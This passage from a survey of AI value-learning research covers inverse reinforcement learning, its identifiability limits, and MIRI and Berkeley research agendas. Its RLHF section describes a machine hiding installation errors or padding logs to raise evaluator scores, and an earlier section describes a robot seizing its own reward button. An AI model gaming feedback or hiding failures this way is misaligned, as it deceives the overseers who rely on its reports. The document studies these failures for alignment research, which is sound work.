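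Only Russell's abstract names IRL, though Evans's describes the same task in other words. The Future of Life Institute counted three projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, including work at Berkeley and Oxford, but did not identify all three. Only Fallenstein's abstract names ontology identification, the problem in MIRI's diamond example. It was an example of several problems on which the team hoped to take "initial steps", and three other topics were higher on the team's list.

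By this count, two or three projects addressed inferring preferences and one addressed ontology identification. But five projects approached values through moral concepts, principles or disagreement, and the priorities paper had said very little about how to do that. Conitzer planned to combine moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning, and to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The prominence of IRL may have drawn some applicants towards it, but it did not stop others from proposing different approaches.

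Ambiguity identification also attracted more researchers and money than its absence from FLI's documents would suggest. Dietterich proposed systems that would notice "unknown unknowns", act cautiously and turn to humans for help. He also wanted them to consider as many variables as possible to detect side effects nobody had thought of. Liang gave the example of a self-driving system that does well in tests without understanding the human values behind the behaviour it has learned. Ziebart's project, *Towards Safer Inductive Learning*, concerned models that become overconfident when new questions differ from old ones. Ziebart had earlier developed a well-known IRL method, so a count based on researchers' reputations would have misclassified his project as IRL work.

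These three projects covered only part of what MIRI wanted, because none proposed to find out why people care more about brains than about wind.

### What the IRL projects set out to do

The final version of the priorities paper described the technique on the assumption that people are nearly rational, but Russell and Evans both asked for money to work on the ways in which they are not. Russell pointed out in his summary that our failure to cure cancer so far is not evidence that we don't care about it. A machine that reasoned better than we do might draw that conclusion if it ignored our limits. Evans wanted methods that could cope with procrastination, addiction and poor route planning, and intended to compare their results with people's own judgements about their preferences.

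Russell also proposed to study the question from his slides about how much people could lose if a machine's values did not match theirs. He evidently still worked on the fragility of value, even though it was left out of one paragraph.

The Future of Life Institute (2018) credited the round with over 40 papers. The programme's own selection lists 43 publications, four of which have titles about inferring people's goals or preferences. One of these introduced cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine work towards a goal that only the person knows. None of the 43 titles mentions ontology. MIRI's papers on the list are mainly about logic and reasoning under uncertainty, while its work on value learning appears as forum posts by Jessica Taylor, a researcher who joined in August 2015.

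MIRI had enough other funding to choose its topics independently of FLI. In a December 2015 fundraising post, it reported raising $631,957 from 263 donors that summer, more than the combined awards to Russell and Evans. It planned to spend about $1.8 million a year, of which FLI grants would cover about $100,000 in 2016. Its review of the year lists several new results on logic, decision theory and self-modifying systems. Under value specification, it lists a workshop paper, an overview paper and Taylor's early work, which an FLI grant supported. MIRI could have put more people on ontology identification but chose other topics, so its slow progress on that problem is only weak evidence that the IRL framing took resources away.

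### The new centre at Berkeley

The two programmes soon had people in common. Russell became a research advisor to MIRI in June 2015. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, did the same in July. In June 2016 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops for more than 50 people, including Russell, from 25 institutions. Evans and Taylor took part in the workshop on specifying preferences.

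Later that year Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant from Open Philanthropy. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2016) describes the centre as building on his research interests. Open Philanthropy listed possible research topics for the centre, beginning with value alignment, and gave IRL as its example of a method. A slide comparing research groups in Andrew Critch's *Superintelligence Alignment* gives cooperative IRL as the centre's example of theoretical work. Critch was at MIRI, so colleagues outside the centre also clearly associated it with the technique.

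Researchers also taught IRL. Russell taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016 with two Berkeley colleagues, and Evans wrote an online textbook to introduce IRL to a wider audience. The course and textbook probably did more for IRL than the 2015 grants, because students can keep using what they learn after a three-year project ends.

By December 2017, FLI itself thought the discussion had become too narrow. Perry (2017), in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, wrote that much of it had focused on IRL and other machine-learning techniques, and that it had mostly been between technical researchers. He said it had largely ignored whose values a machine should follow, whose preferences to combine, and what to do when people are unsure about morality.

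Perry was introducing a workshop meant to fill this gap, so he had a reason to emphasise it. Two years earlier, FLI had funded Conitzer and Rossi to work on closely related questions, and Rossi spoke at the workshop. "Largely ignored" seems too strong, but Perry's remark is the most direct contemporary evidence that IRL had come to dominate the discussion. The programme also included a talk on how AI might manipulate people, one of the MIRI problems that the priorities paper left out.

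### How much the paper itself mattered

Russell, the first author of the priorities paper, had posed the question behind IRL in 1998 and might well have built a research centre around it without the paper. Some of the paper's apparent influence may therefore be due to his existing interests. It would be better evidence of influence if researchers with no earlier connection to IRL had taken it up after reading the paper, but the grant records do not include people's reasons for choosing their topics.

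The list of winners also leaves out most of the applicants. About 260 teams were unsuccessful, and FLI kept the peer review confidential, so the list doesn't show how many of them proposed IRL. If 50 had, the paper would look influential and the reviewers sceptical, but if none had, Russell and Evans might have been the only people interested.

The evidence linking the open letter to the money is clearer. Musk said he was committing $10 million because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important. The letter those researchers signed did not mention value learning. Some of the money it helped bring in paid for work on IRL, but some also paid for Fallenstein's project. Helping to raise that money is different from persuading researchers that IRL was the right method.

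### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI returned to two of the neglected problems in 2016, in its agenda for machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research topics. One was ambiguity identification, under almost the same name as before. Another was how to give a machine goals about the state of the world instead of about its sensory data, the problem in Soares's story of the abandoned friend. Ontology identification, normative uncertainty and the question of whose values count did not get their own topics.

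In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor illustrated the problem of goals about the world with a robot that makes sandwiches. A person watches the robot and presses a button to reward it for doing well. A sufficiently capable robot would get more reward by taking the button and pressing it itself. Taylor wanted a robot that would keep getting better at making sandwiches as it became more capable, without ever gaining a reason to do something else.

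For ambiguity, Taylor described an existing method called "Knows What It Knows" learning. The machine starts with a set of candidate models and assumes that one of them, *h\**, is correct. For each new input *x* there is a true answer *y* = *h\**(*x*), which is a probability, such as the chance that a person would label a picture as a cat. The machine has two options:

- It can give an estimate *ŷ*. If |*ŷ* − *y*| is greater than a fixed tolerance *ε*, it loses.
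- It can declare the input ambiguous, and then it sees the label a person gives.

The aim is to avoid losing without requesting labels too often. The machine compares the models that have done well so far. If their outputs differ by more than *ε*, it requests a label, which helps it rule some of them out. With a small finite set of models, or a simple linear class with few dimensions, it can succeed with high probability with a limited number of requests.

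Human values do not fit these conditions well. If a machine has to consider that wind, altitude and thousands of other features might matter, it needs a very large set of models, and many of them will disagree about cases that no person would think worth discussing. The set may not include the correct model, which Taylor called one of the main problems with the method.

Taylor was also working on a weaker assumption, which lets the machine be wrong about how likely each possible labelling rule is but doesn't let it dismiss a likely one. Formally, *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*, where *P* is the unknown correct distribution over rules and *Q* is the machine's own. If *k* is 10 and a rule's correct probability is 20%, the machine has to give it at least 2%. Taylor reported early results suggesting that a machine could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes under this assumption,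 at least in some settings.

Taylor and colleagues wanted very strong guarantees, such as a machine that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, so methods that are right about 95% of the time would not be enough. They noted that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, covers almost the same problem as robustness to distributional change. Distributional change is a difference between the training data and the data the machine receives later. Mainstream machine learning thus included work on ambiguity identification, though usually as a question about reliable predictions rather than values.

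### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguished two kinds of value learning. Narrow value learning means learning what someone wants well enough to help with a particular task. A travel agent, for example, can learn that a customer hates early flights and will pay extra for a window seat without knowing what she thinks makes a life go well. Ambitious value learning would try to learn everything people care about.

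Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defined the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for a machine to maximise. The function has to be good enough for the machine to do better than people could on their own. Shah pointed out that much work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries only to imitate people, which would at best match their performance.

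Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data to see whether the ambitious version could work even in principle. Under that assumption, researchers could place a person in any simulated world, with false memories of a whole life, and record what she did. This removes practical difficulties such as a machine acting before it has learned enough, but not the need to tell the person's mistakes from her values, because a machine that copies her mistakes can't improve on her choices.

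A reader objected that someone who had lived a different life might have different values, so the simulations might not reveal a single utility function. Shah had no plan for this, and replied that anyone who accepts the objection has good reason to doubt the whole idea of finding a person's true utility function. Another suggestion was that the machine ask people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn from those lives. Shah thought this might work, but it assumes that people are not mistaken about how they want to live. The exchange raises MIRI's problem of normative uncertainty again, since people may be unsure which process of reflection to trust.

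The priorities paper had the ambitious aim of value learning for powerful systems that act across many domains, but the technique it put first, IRL, was better suited to narrow work. A researcher could use IRL to improve a car or a household robot and reasonably describe the result as progress on learning human values. This made it easier to begin, but success at the narrow task did not show that the ambitious one was possible. Evans's proposal addressed both, with plans to test his methods on real choices and to investigate whether they could ever learn "the entirety of human values".

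MIRI's aims also narrowed. Taylor's talk was about machines that carry out large but fairly definite tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. She contrasted these with a machine that learns human values and does what people would approve of after enough reflection. The hope was that the simpler kind of machine could prevent global catastrophes, leaving more time to work on the other kind. This is one reason a MIRI agenda from 2016 could leave normative uncertainty for later. Because this change came from MIRI's own strategy, IRL was not the only reason the field narrowed.

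### The later history of the neglected problems

Ontology identification came up again in 2021 in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. The report describes a hypothetical machine that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might trick the cameras so that the picture looks normal even though the diamond is gone. The machine's internal model might include the theft, and the problem is to train the machine to report it truthfully. This is hard partly because the model may not represent the world in terms that match a human idea such as "the diamond is still there".

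The example combines MIRI's examples of the diamond and the abandoned friend, whose apparent safety also hides bad news. In 2014, MIRI wanted the machine's goal to keep its meaning when the machine's model changed. Christiano and his colleagues instead asked for an honest answer about the diamond, which would leave people to decide what to do about it.

Questions about morality and about whose values count also stayed on the agenda. A map of AI safety research from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes normative uncertainty and several of MIRI's other topics, but this does not show that anyone was working on them. A 2024 paper on using social choice theory to handle conflicting human feedback is better evidence. Conitzer and Russell, who had received separate FLI grants in 2015 for moral judgement and for IRL, are among its authors.

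"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also from 2024, went further. It argued that preferences are a poor substitute for human values, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. On this view, a machine that inferred everyone's preferences perfectly would still need a different account of what it ought to do.

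## Mathematical results on inferring values from behaviour

The 2014 agenda described value learning in words and examples. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had a mathematical definition, so researchers could write algorithms for it and prove what any algorithm could recover from a person's behaviour. This is the mainstream framing's clearest contribution. Many of the proofs establish limits on what can be recovered, and some of those limits are precise versions of problems that the priorities paper left out.

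### Markov decision processes and the zero reward

The definition uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts again and again in a changing environment. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts only *γ* times as much
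- a reward function *R*

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In IRL the observer knows the policy and every part of the process except the reward.

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a policy optimal. Call the action that the agent takes in each state *a*₁. Let *P*₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that action, *P*ₐ the table for some other action, and *I* the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action,

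(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state, the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it starts there and keeps to its policy. Multiplying by *P*₁ − *P*ₐ compares the value of the states the chosen action leads to with the value of those the alternative leads to. The formula therefore requires that the agent could never gain by choosing a different action.

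Suppose a cat can spend each hour in the kitchen or the garden and always picks the garden. The condition then reduces to *R*(garden) ≥ *R*(kitchen). Garden and kitchen rewards of 6 and 5 satisfy it, as do 100 and 0, or 0 and 0. All-zero rewards satisfy the condition in every environment, because they make all the values zero, so no action is better than any other and any behaviour is optimal.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy and treated it as a key issue. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* that the constraints alone leave nothing to maximise. Ng and Russell added two rules for choosing a reward, which The Gradient describes. First, the observer prefers a reward that makes the agent's action better than the next-best action by as much as possible, with a limit on the size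 of the rewards so that the gap can't grow for ever. Second, the observer subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward and makes the answer simpler. Standard linear programming software can then find the best reward quickly.

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the wide-gap rule by itself assigns the cat a reward of 1 for the garden and −1 for the kitchen, even though the cat may only slightly prefer the garden. The rule selects the reward that makes the behaviour look most purposeful, but the behaviour doesn't support that reward over others that also explain it.

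Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, since the two sets differ only in their unit and zero point. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because it is consistent with any behaviour, but an observer can exclude it by assuming that the agent wants something. The remaining ambiguity comes from giving the agent too few choices. For example, a cat with only two rooms never shows what it would give up for fish. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can redesign the environment at will can remove this ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

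A psychologist can do something like this with a mouse and a set of mazes. Doing it for everything a person values would require the simulated lives in Shah's thought experiment. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

Shortage of data is a smaller obstacle. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied processes with *n* states and *k* actions in which each action leads to at most *d* possible states. The data their method needs grows as *d*² log(*nk*), so a process with a thousand times as many states may need only about twice as much. However, the method finds a reward that would produce the behaviour, which may not be the agent's actual reward.

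### Noisy choices

A customer who prefers tea may still order coffee now and then. Under Ng and Russell's condition, the only rewards that fit both orders are those that make tea and coffee equally good. Most later work therefore uses a noisy-choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its value:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βv*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βv*(*b*)), where the sum is over all the options *b*.

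The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses what she prefers. If tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth 0 and *β* is 1, she orders tea with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%. If *β* is 3, the probability is 95%. In this model, large mistakes are also rarer than small ones, which is often true of people.

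*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used this model to infer reward functions from behaviour. The observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates it after each action. Suppose a waiter thinks the customer is equally likely to prefer tea by one unit or coffee by one unit, and takes *β* to be 1. After seven orders for tea and three for coffee, the odds in favour of tea are *e*⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1, so he should be 98% sure that the customer prefers tea. In a longer task, *v*(*a*) is the total reward that the person could expect after action *a* if she chose perfectly from then on.

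This method doesn't need a perfect expert, and it keeps track of what the observer doesn't know. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when an expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm gives the single most probable reward for an observer who expected most rewards to be close to zero. The preference for simple rewards, which Ng and Russell had presented as a rule of thumb, was thus an assumption about the agent. In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experimenters could make this comparison because the agents were programs whose rewards they had chosen, but there is no such right answer for a person.

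*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, applied a similar exponential rule to whole sequences of decisions. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), a descendant of their method had become the most popular form of IRL.

### How much of the reward an observer can recover

Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones, because their frequencies show how strong a preference is. A customer who orders tea 73% of the time must, if *β* is 1, value it one unit more than coffee. The difficulty returns when actions have consequences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that fit a noisy chooser's behaviour. Write *π*(*a*|*s*) for the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*. Choose any number *v*(*s*)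 for each state. Then the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*β*) log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*)*v*(*s′*),

where the sum is over the possible next states *s′*, produces exactly the behaviour observed, and *v*(*s*) turns out to be the value of each state under it.

With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to one. The other 100 are the values of *v*, which can be chosen freely. As a result, the observer can't tell whether someone acted for the sake of the action or for what it leads to. For example, a woman who cycles to work may love cycling, or she may hate it but love arriving early.

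Cao and his colleagues also showed that if the observer sees the same person act under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward fits both sets of behaviour, apart from an added constant. If the cyclist changes jobs and her new office opens late, the observer can tell from her choice of transport whether she cared about the ride. This works only if her rewards stay the same when her circumstances change, which is plausible for a new job but much less so for a very different life.

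Whether an observer can identify the reward also depends on the environment. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied which decision processes make this possible. Some do not. For example, if an offshore worker spends alternate weeks on an oil rig and ashore whatever he does, an observer can learn from his choices which cabin he likes best on the rig and which town he likes best on land, but not whether he would rather be at sea or at home, because he never has that choice.

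*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a case in which the reward could not be identified however many experts were observed. The paper gets around this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The weights are easier to find when there are fewer features. This assumption is sensible for a car, but for human values it brings back MIRI's original difficulty, because somebody has to list the features, and any feature left off the list gets no weight.

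### Telling wants from mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns what she wants into what she does. In the tea example, this knowledge is the number *β*. If coffee is instead worth 1 and tea 0, and *β* is −1, the customer tends to pick the option she values less, and the formula again gives tea a probability of 73%. No number of orders can distinguish this customer from the original one. The waiter, who took *β* to be 1, became 98% sure that she preferred tea, but if he had taken it to be −1, the same ten orders would have made him 98% sure that she preferred coffee.

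Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in general. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the policy and wants to recover the planner and reward function from it. Armstrong and Mindermann first proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

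Building on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they showed that if nothing restricts the reward, every policy a machine might follow loses at least half the maximum possible amount under some reward function. Unlike in Amin and Singh's setting, watching the person in more environments does not remove this risk, because a strange enough planner can account for her behaviour in all of them.

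Theorems of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual answer is to prefer simple explanations. Nobody can prove from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but "it rises every day" is simpler than "it rises every day until Tuesday". Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that this answer does not work here. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a customer who always orders tea, these explanations are all very short:

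- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule of ordering tea.
- She wants to order tea for its own sake, and always does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid ordering tea, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Any explanation of her behaviour can be run to produce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three explanations adds only a line or two to that description, so they are among the simplest available, however complicated she is.

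It is just as easy to construct an explanation with the opposite reward. If the true reward is negated and the planner reverses the sign before it starts, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore does not distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and they assumed a "reasonable" one, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. Small differences in length can still matter, because an observer who halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program would rate one that is 10 bits longer about a thousand times less likely. But the true explanation could be the longer one, and then no later observation could correct the mistake.

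Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured, and gave arguments for, the claim that the explanation most of us would accept is much more complicated than the three above. It has to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay, and why this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and people change their minds about them. The result about reversed rewards does not depend on this conjecture.

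In most sciences, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, gives the example of rival theories of gravity, either of which an engineer could use. The choice between theories matters for preferences because a machine will act on them. Both accounts of the tea drinker predict her next order equally well, but a machine built to please her will bring tea on one account and coffee on the other.

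The theorem still applies if we ask a person what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that gets everything backwards will get her answer backwards too. Armstrong and Mindermann compared the result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The best reply is that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, although the theorem applies to us as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann took this as evidence that people share what they called normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hoped that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. In the tea example, assuming that *β* is positive is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. The "rational or nearly rational actor" in the final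 version of the priorities paper is an assumption of the same kind. IRL therefore remains possible under the theorem, but an engineer has to supply assumptions that a machine can't learn by observing behaviour.

The simplest assumption, that *β* is positive, fails in some cases. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. An observer who made this assumption would conclude that the children want fewer treats.

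Armstrong held posts at both MIRI and Oxford, MIRI helped fund the work, and the paper thanks Yudkowsky and Russell. By 2017, people from MIRI's side were using the mathematics of IRL to make their own objections precise.

### Errors in the model of the person

If every method needs assumptions about people, it matters how wrong those assumptions can be before the answer becomes dangerous. Some errors do little harm. If the waiter thinks that *β* is 2 when it is really 1, he will conclude that the customer values tea half a unit more than coffee instead of one unit more, but he will still know to bring tea. The same is true in longer tasks, because halving every reward halves every value, which the doubled *β* cancels out. The error matters more if a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because the assumed *β* sets the scale of each person's inferred values.

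An observer who is wrong about a person's patience can give her bad advice with confidence. Suppose that passing an exam in ten days' time is worth 10 to a student whose discount factor is 0.9 a day. The exam is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, to her today, and she decides not to study. An observer who knows her discount factor can conclude only that studying costs her at least 3.5. Now suppose a machine has to advise her using a more patient factor of 0.95, which makes the exam worth about 6 today. She should study if it costs her 5 but not if it costs her 7, and her behaviour fits both. An observer who wrongly took her own factor to be 0.95 would do worse than one who knew it was 0.9. He would conclude that studying costs her at least 6 and confidently advise against it, even if the true cost were 5.

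Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version. One can assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and add *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. For an agent whose discount factor is *γ*, the additions cancel along any path, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. They therefore can't change what the agent does, so an observer can't detect them. With any other discount factor they don't cancel, and they give the agent a reason to seek some states and avoid others. Skalse and Abate also showed that these additions can be of any size, so they can outweigh everything the observer did learn.

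The theorem describes the worst case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives some idea of how often that case arises in small artificial environments where the experts share a reward but differ in patience. In one toy environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested was compatible with some reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With all the experts included, only the correct discount factors worked, so watching people with different degrees of patience can help reveal how patient each one is.

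Cao and his colleagues pointed out that many popular IRL methods tacitly make this kind of assumption by treating people as if they consider only the immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar problem with repeated mistakes. The noisy-choice model treats errors as random, so they should average out over many choices. If someone intends to quit smoking but fails every day, each failure counts under the model as further evidence that she wants to smoke.

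Another common mistake is to confuse means with ends. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) present a three-state example from a paper he wrote with Henrik Marklund and Alex Infanger. The example could describe a man who, to use illustrative numbers, spends about 100 hours at home between trips, at a reward of 0 an hour. He then spends an hour at the airport, which he dislikes (−1), and an hour on a beach, which he loves (40). He averages about 0.4 an hour over the whole cycle. A machine that sees him go to the airport repeatedly gives it a reward of 2, as if he mildly enjoyed it. Under the machine's rewards, travelling as he does now averages about 0.4 an hour and staying at the airport averages 2. The machine therefore keeps him at the airport for ever, at a true reward of −1 an hour, the worst result any plan could produce.

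The machine was right about home and the beach and only slightly wrong about the airport. According to the theorem in the notes, however small the fixed share of means mixed in with ends, there are environments like this one, with a large reward that is slow to arrive, in which the machine's best plan is the worst one for the person. This is an exact example of a small error in a goal leading to a very bad outcome, as the fragility thesis predicts, but it does not show that human life resembles these environments.

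The mistake has occurred in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained a program on people's choices between short clips of play, and it learned to stop at the top of the ladder. People had presumably favoured clips in which the player was getting closer to the key, and the program treated being close to the key as the goal. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model of choice that adds the value of the position where each clip ends, so that the program can learn separately what people enjoy and what they expect to come next.

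### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

In the methods above, the person knows what state she is in, but Soares's story of the friend in hiding was about someone who does not. Russell returned to the subject as a co-author of *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues. It deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a machine learns a reward from people's comparisons of examples of its behaviour. Lang and his colleagues asked what happens if the people see only part of what the machine did.

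Lang and his colleagues assumed that an evaluator forms beliefs about what she can't see and scores the behaviour by its average value under those beliefs. She then chooses between examples by the noisy-choice rule. In one of their illustrations, a machine installs software. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to her and a failed one 0. If the log shows an error, she gives 0. If the log is short and clean, she thinks it 90% likely that the installation worked, so she gives 9. A machine that can't install the software therefore gains 9 points by hiding the error message. They called this deceptive inflation.

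A machine that succeeds has a different incentive, which is to print a long log proving its success. The log is tiresome to read, and this lowers the value of the outcome to her by half a point. She would rate this outcome 9.5, but if she knew everything, she would prefer success without the log, which is worth 10. Lang and his colleagues called this overjustification, because the machine takes up her time to improve her opinion of it.

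They proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. Suppose that training finds the policy with the highest average score from the evaluator, but that this policy is not the best one for her. Its score is at least as high as the best policy's but its true worth is lower, so her opinion of it must be more favourable relative to the truth. She must therefore overestimate it more, on average, than she overestimates the best policy, or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees.

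This confirms that the core of MIRI's objection to rewards defined on observations applies to a method the AI industry uses. The machine in the example learns to hide errors because hiding them scores well, not because it wants to deceive anyone.

The same work shows that values can sometimes be inferred despite this objection. Lang and his colleagues considered a machine that is given what the evaluator sees and what she believes as a result. It can treat her 9 for a clean log as a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the value of success and 10% on the value of a hidden failure. That average is compatible with values of 10 and 0, but also with 9 and 9, in which case hidden failures would be perfectly acceptable to her. If another comparison shows that success is worth 10, then a hidden failure must be worth 0. In some environments her feedback determines all her values in this way,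 apart from a constant, while in others some ambiguity remains however much feedback she gives.

The solution depends on an accurate model of her beliefs. If the machine overestimates how suspicious she is of clean logs, its calculations will be wrong. Whether the machine deceives her in this example therefore depends on the operator modelling that MIRI had asked for in 2014 and that the priorities paper reduced to a clause.

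### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

Even if an observer has the right model of a person and interprets all her behaviour correctly, most of what she cares about will never have come up in that behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx is sure that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, though he has never met the man or seen him near a scorpion. A machine that learns only from behaviour would need to have watched the cousin run away from a scorpion to know this.

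Sotala had raised the same difficulty in 2016 with an example from American law. Landowners traditionally owned the space above their land without limit. When aircraft arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that ownership stopped at some height, because otherwise every flight across the country would be trespassing. A record of landowners' preferences before 1900 would have shown that they wanted their rights to extend upwards, but not why, so it could not have shown how little they would lose by giving up their rights to the higher airspace.

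De Font-Reaulx's answer is to infer values from other values. People want many things because those things lead to something else they want. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects.

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and the impact is how much she believes *o* changes the expected value of *x*. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about vaccinations for their own sake, this one is worth 6 to her. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine can also work backwards, inferring from her getting vaccinated that she wants to avoid flu.

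Standard IRL might record only that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. This repeats the airport mistake and loses the information that would let the machine predict what she thinks of masks or flu medicine. De Font-Reaulx believes that researchers overlooked this because a utility function can represent that she values both vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination because of health.

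He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, contrary to the view that MIRI took from Yudkowsky. His examples support a narrower claim. The scorpion is an easy case because it threatens health, which almost everyone values, and most disasters are easy for the same reason. This would help a great deal with MIRI's cancer machine, which could work out that people object to being kidnapped for experiments. It helps less with the happy-looking figure that has no brain, because whether such a thing matters for its own sake is a question about *r*(*o*), which the formula takes as given. If people have many such basic values, the machine still has to learn each of them, and any it misses will be absent from every value it derives.

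The method also does not correct people's false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who values smoking only because he thinks it is nearly harmless. Inferring his beliefs and values perfectly would show that he wants a cigarette but would not want one if he knew the facts. It would not determine whether a machine should help him smoke.

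## Mathematical results on objectives that leave something out

A machine's goal may leave out something people care about, whether a person wrote the goal or the machine inferred it from behaviour. If value is fragile, as MIRI believed, one omission could ruin the outcome, and a machine that had learned 99% of human values might be little better than one that had learned none. The priorities paper did not mention this possibility. Researchers have since proved several theorems about incomplete goals, and these results help show when the fragility thesis holds.

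### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, now on the website Read the Sequences, relies heavily on his earlier posts and does not set out its steps in order. They can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human value has many dimensions, and there is more than one whose loss would by itself make the future nearly worthless.
2. A mind does not come to share human values just by being intelligent.
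3. Valuable things come about only when something that values them acts to produce them.
4. Whatever shapes the future will be powerful enough to get what it wants, and nobody will be able to correct it.
5. Therefore, unless the goals that shape the future inherit human values reliably and in detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

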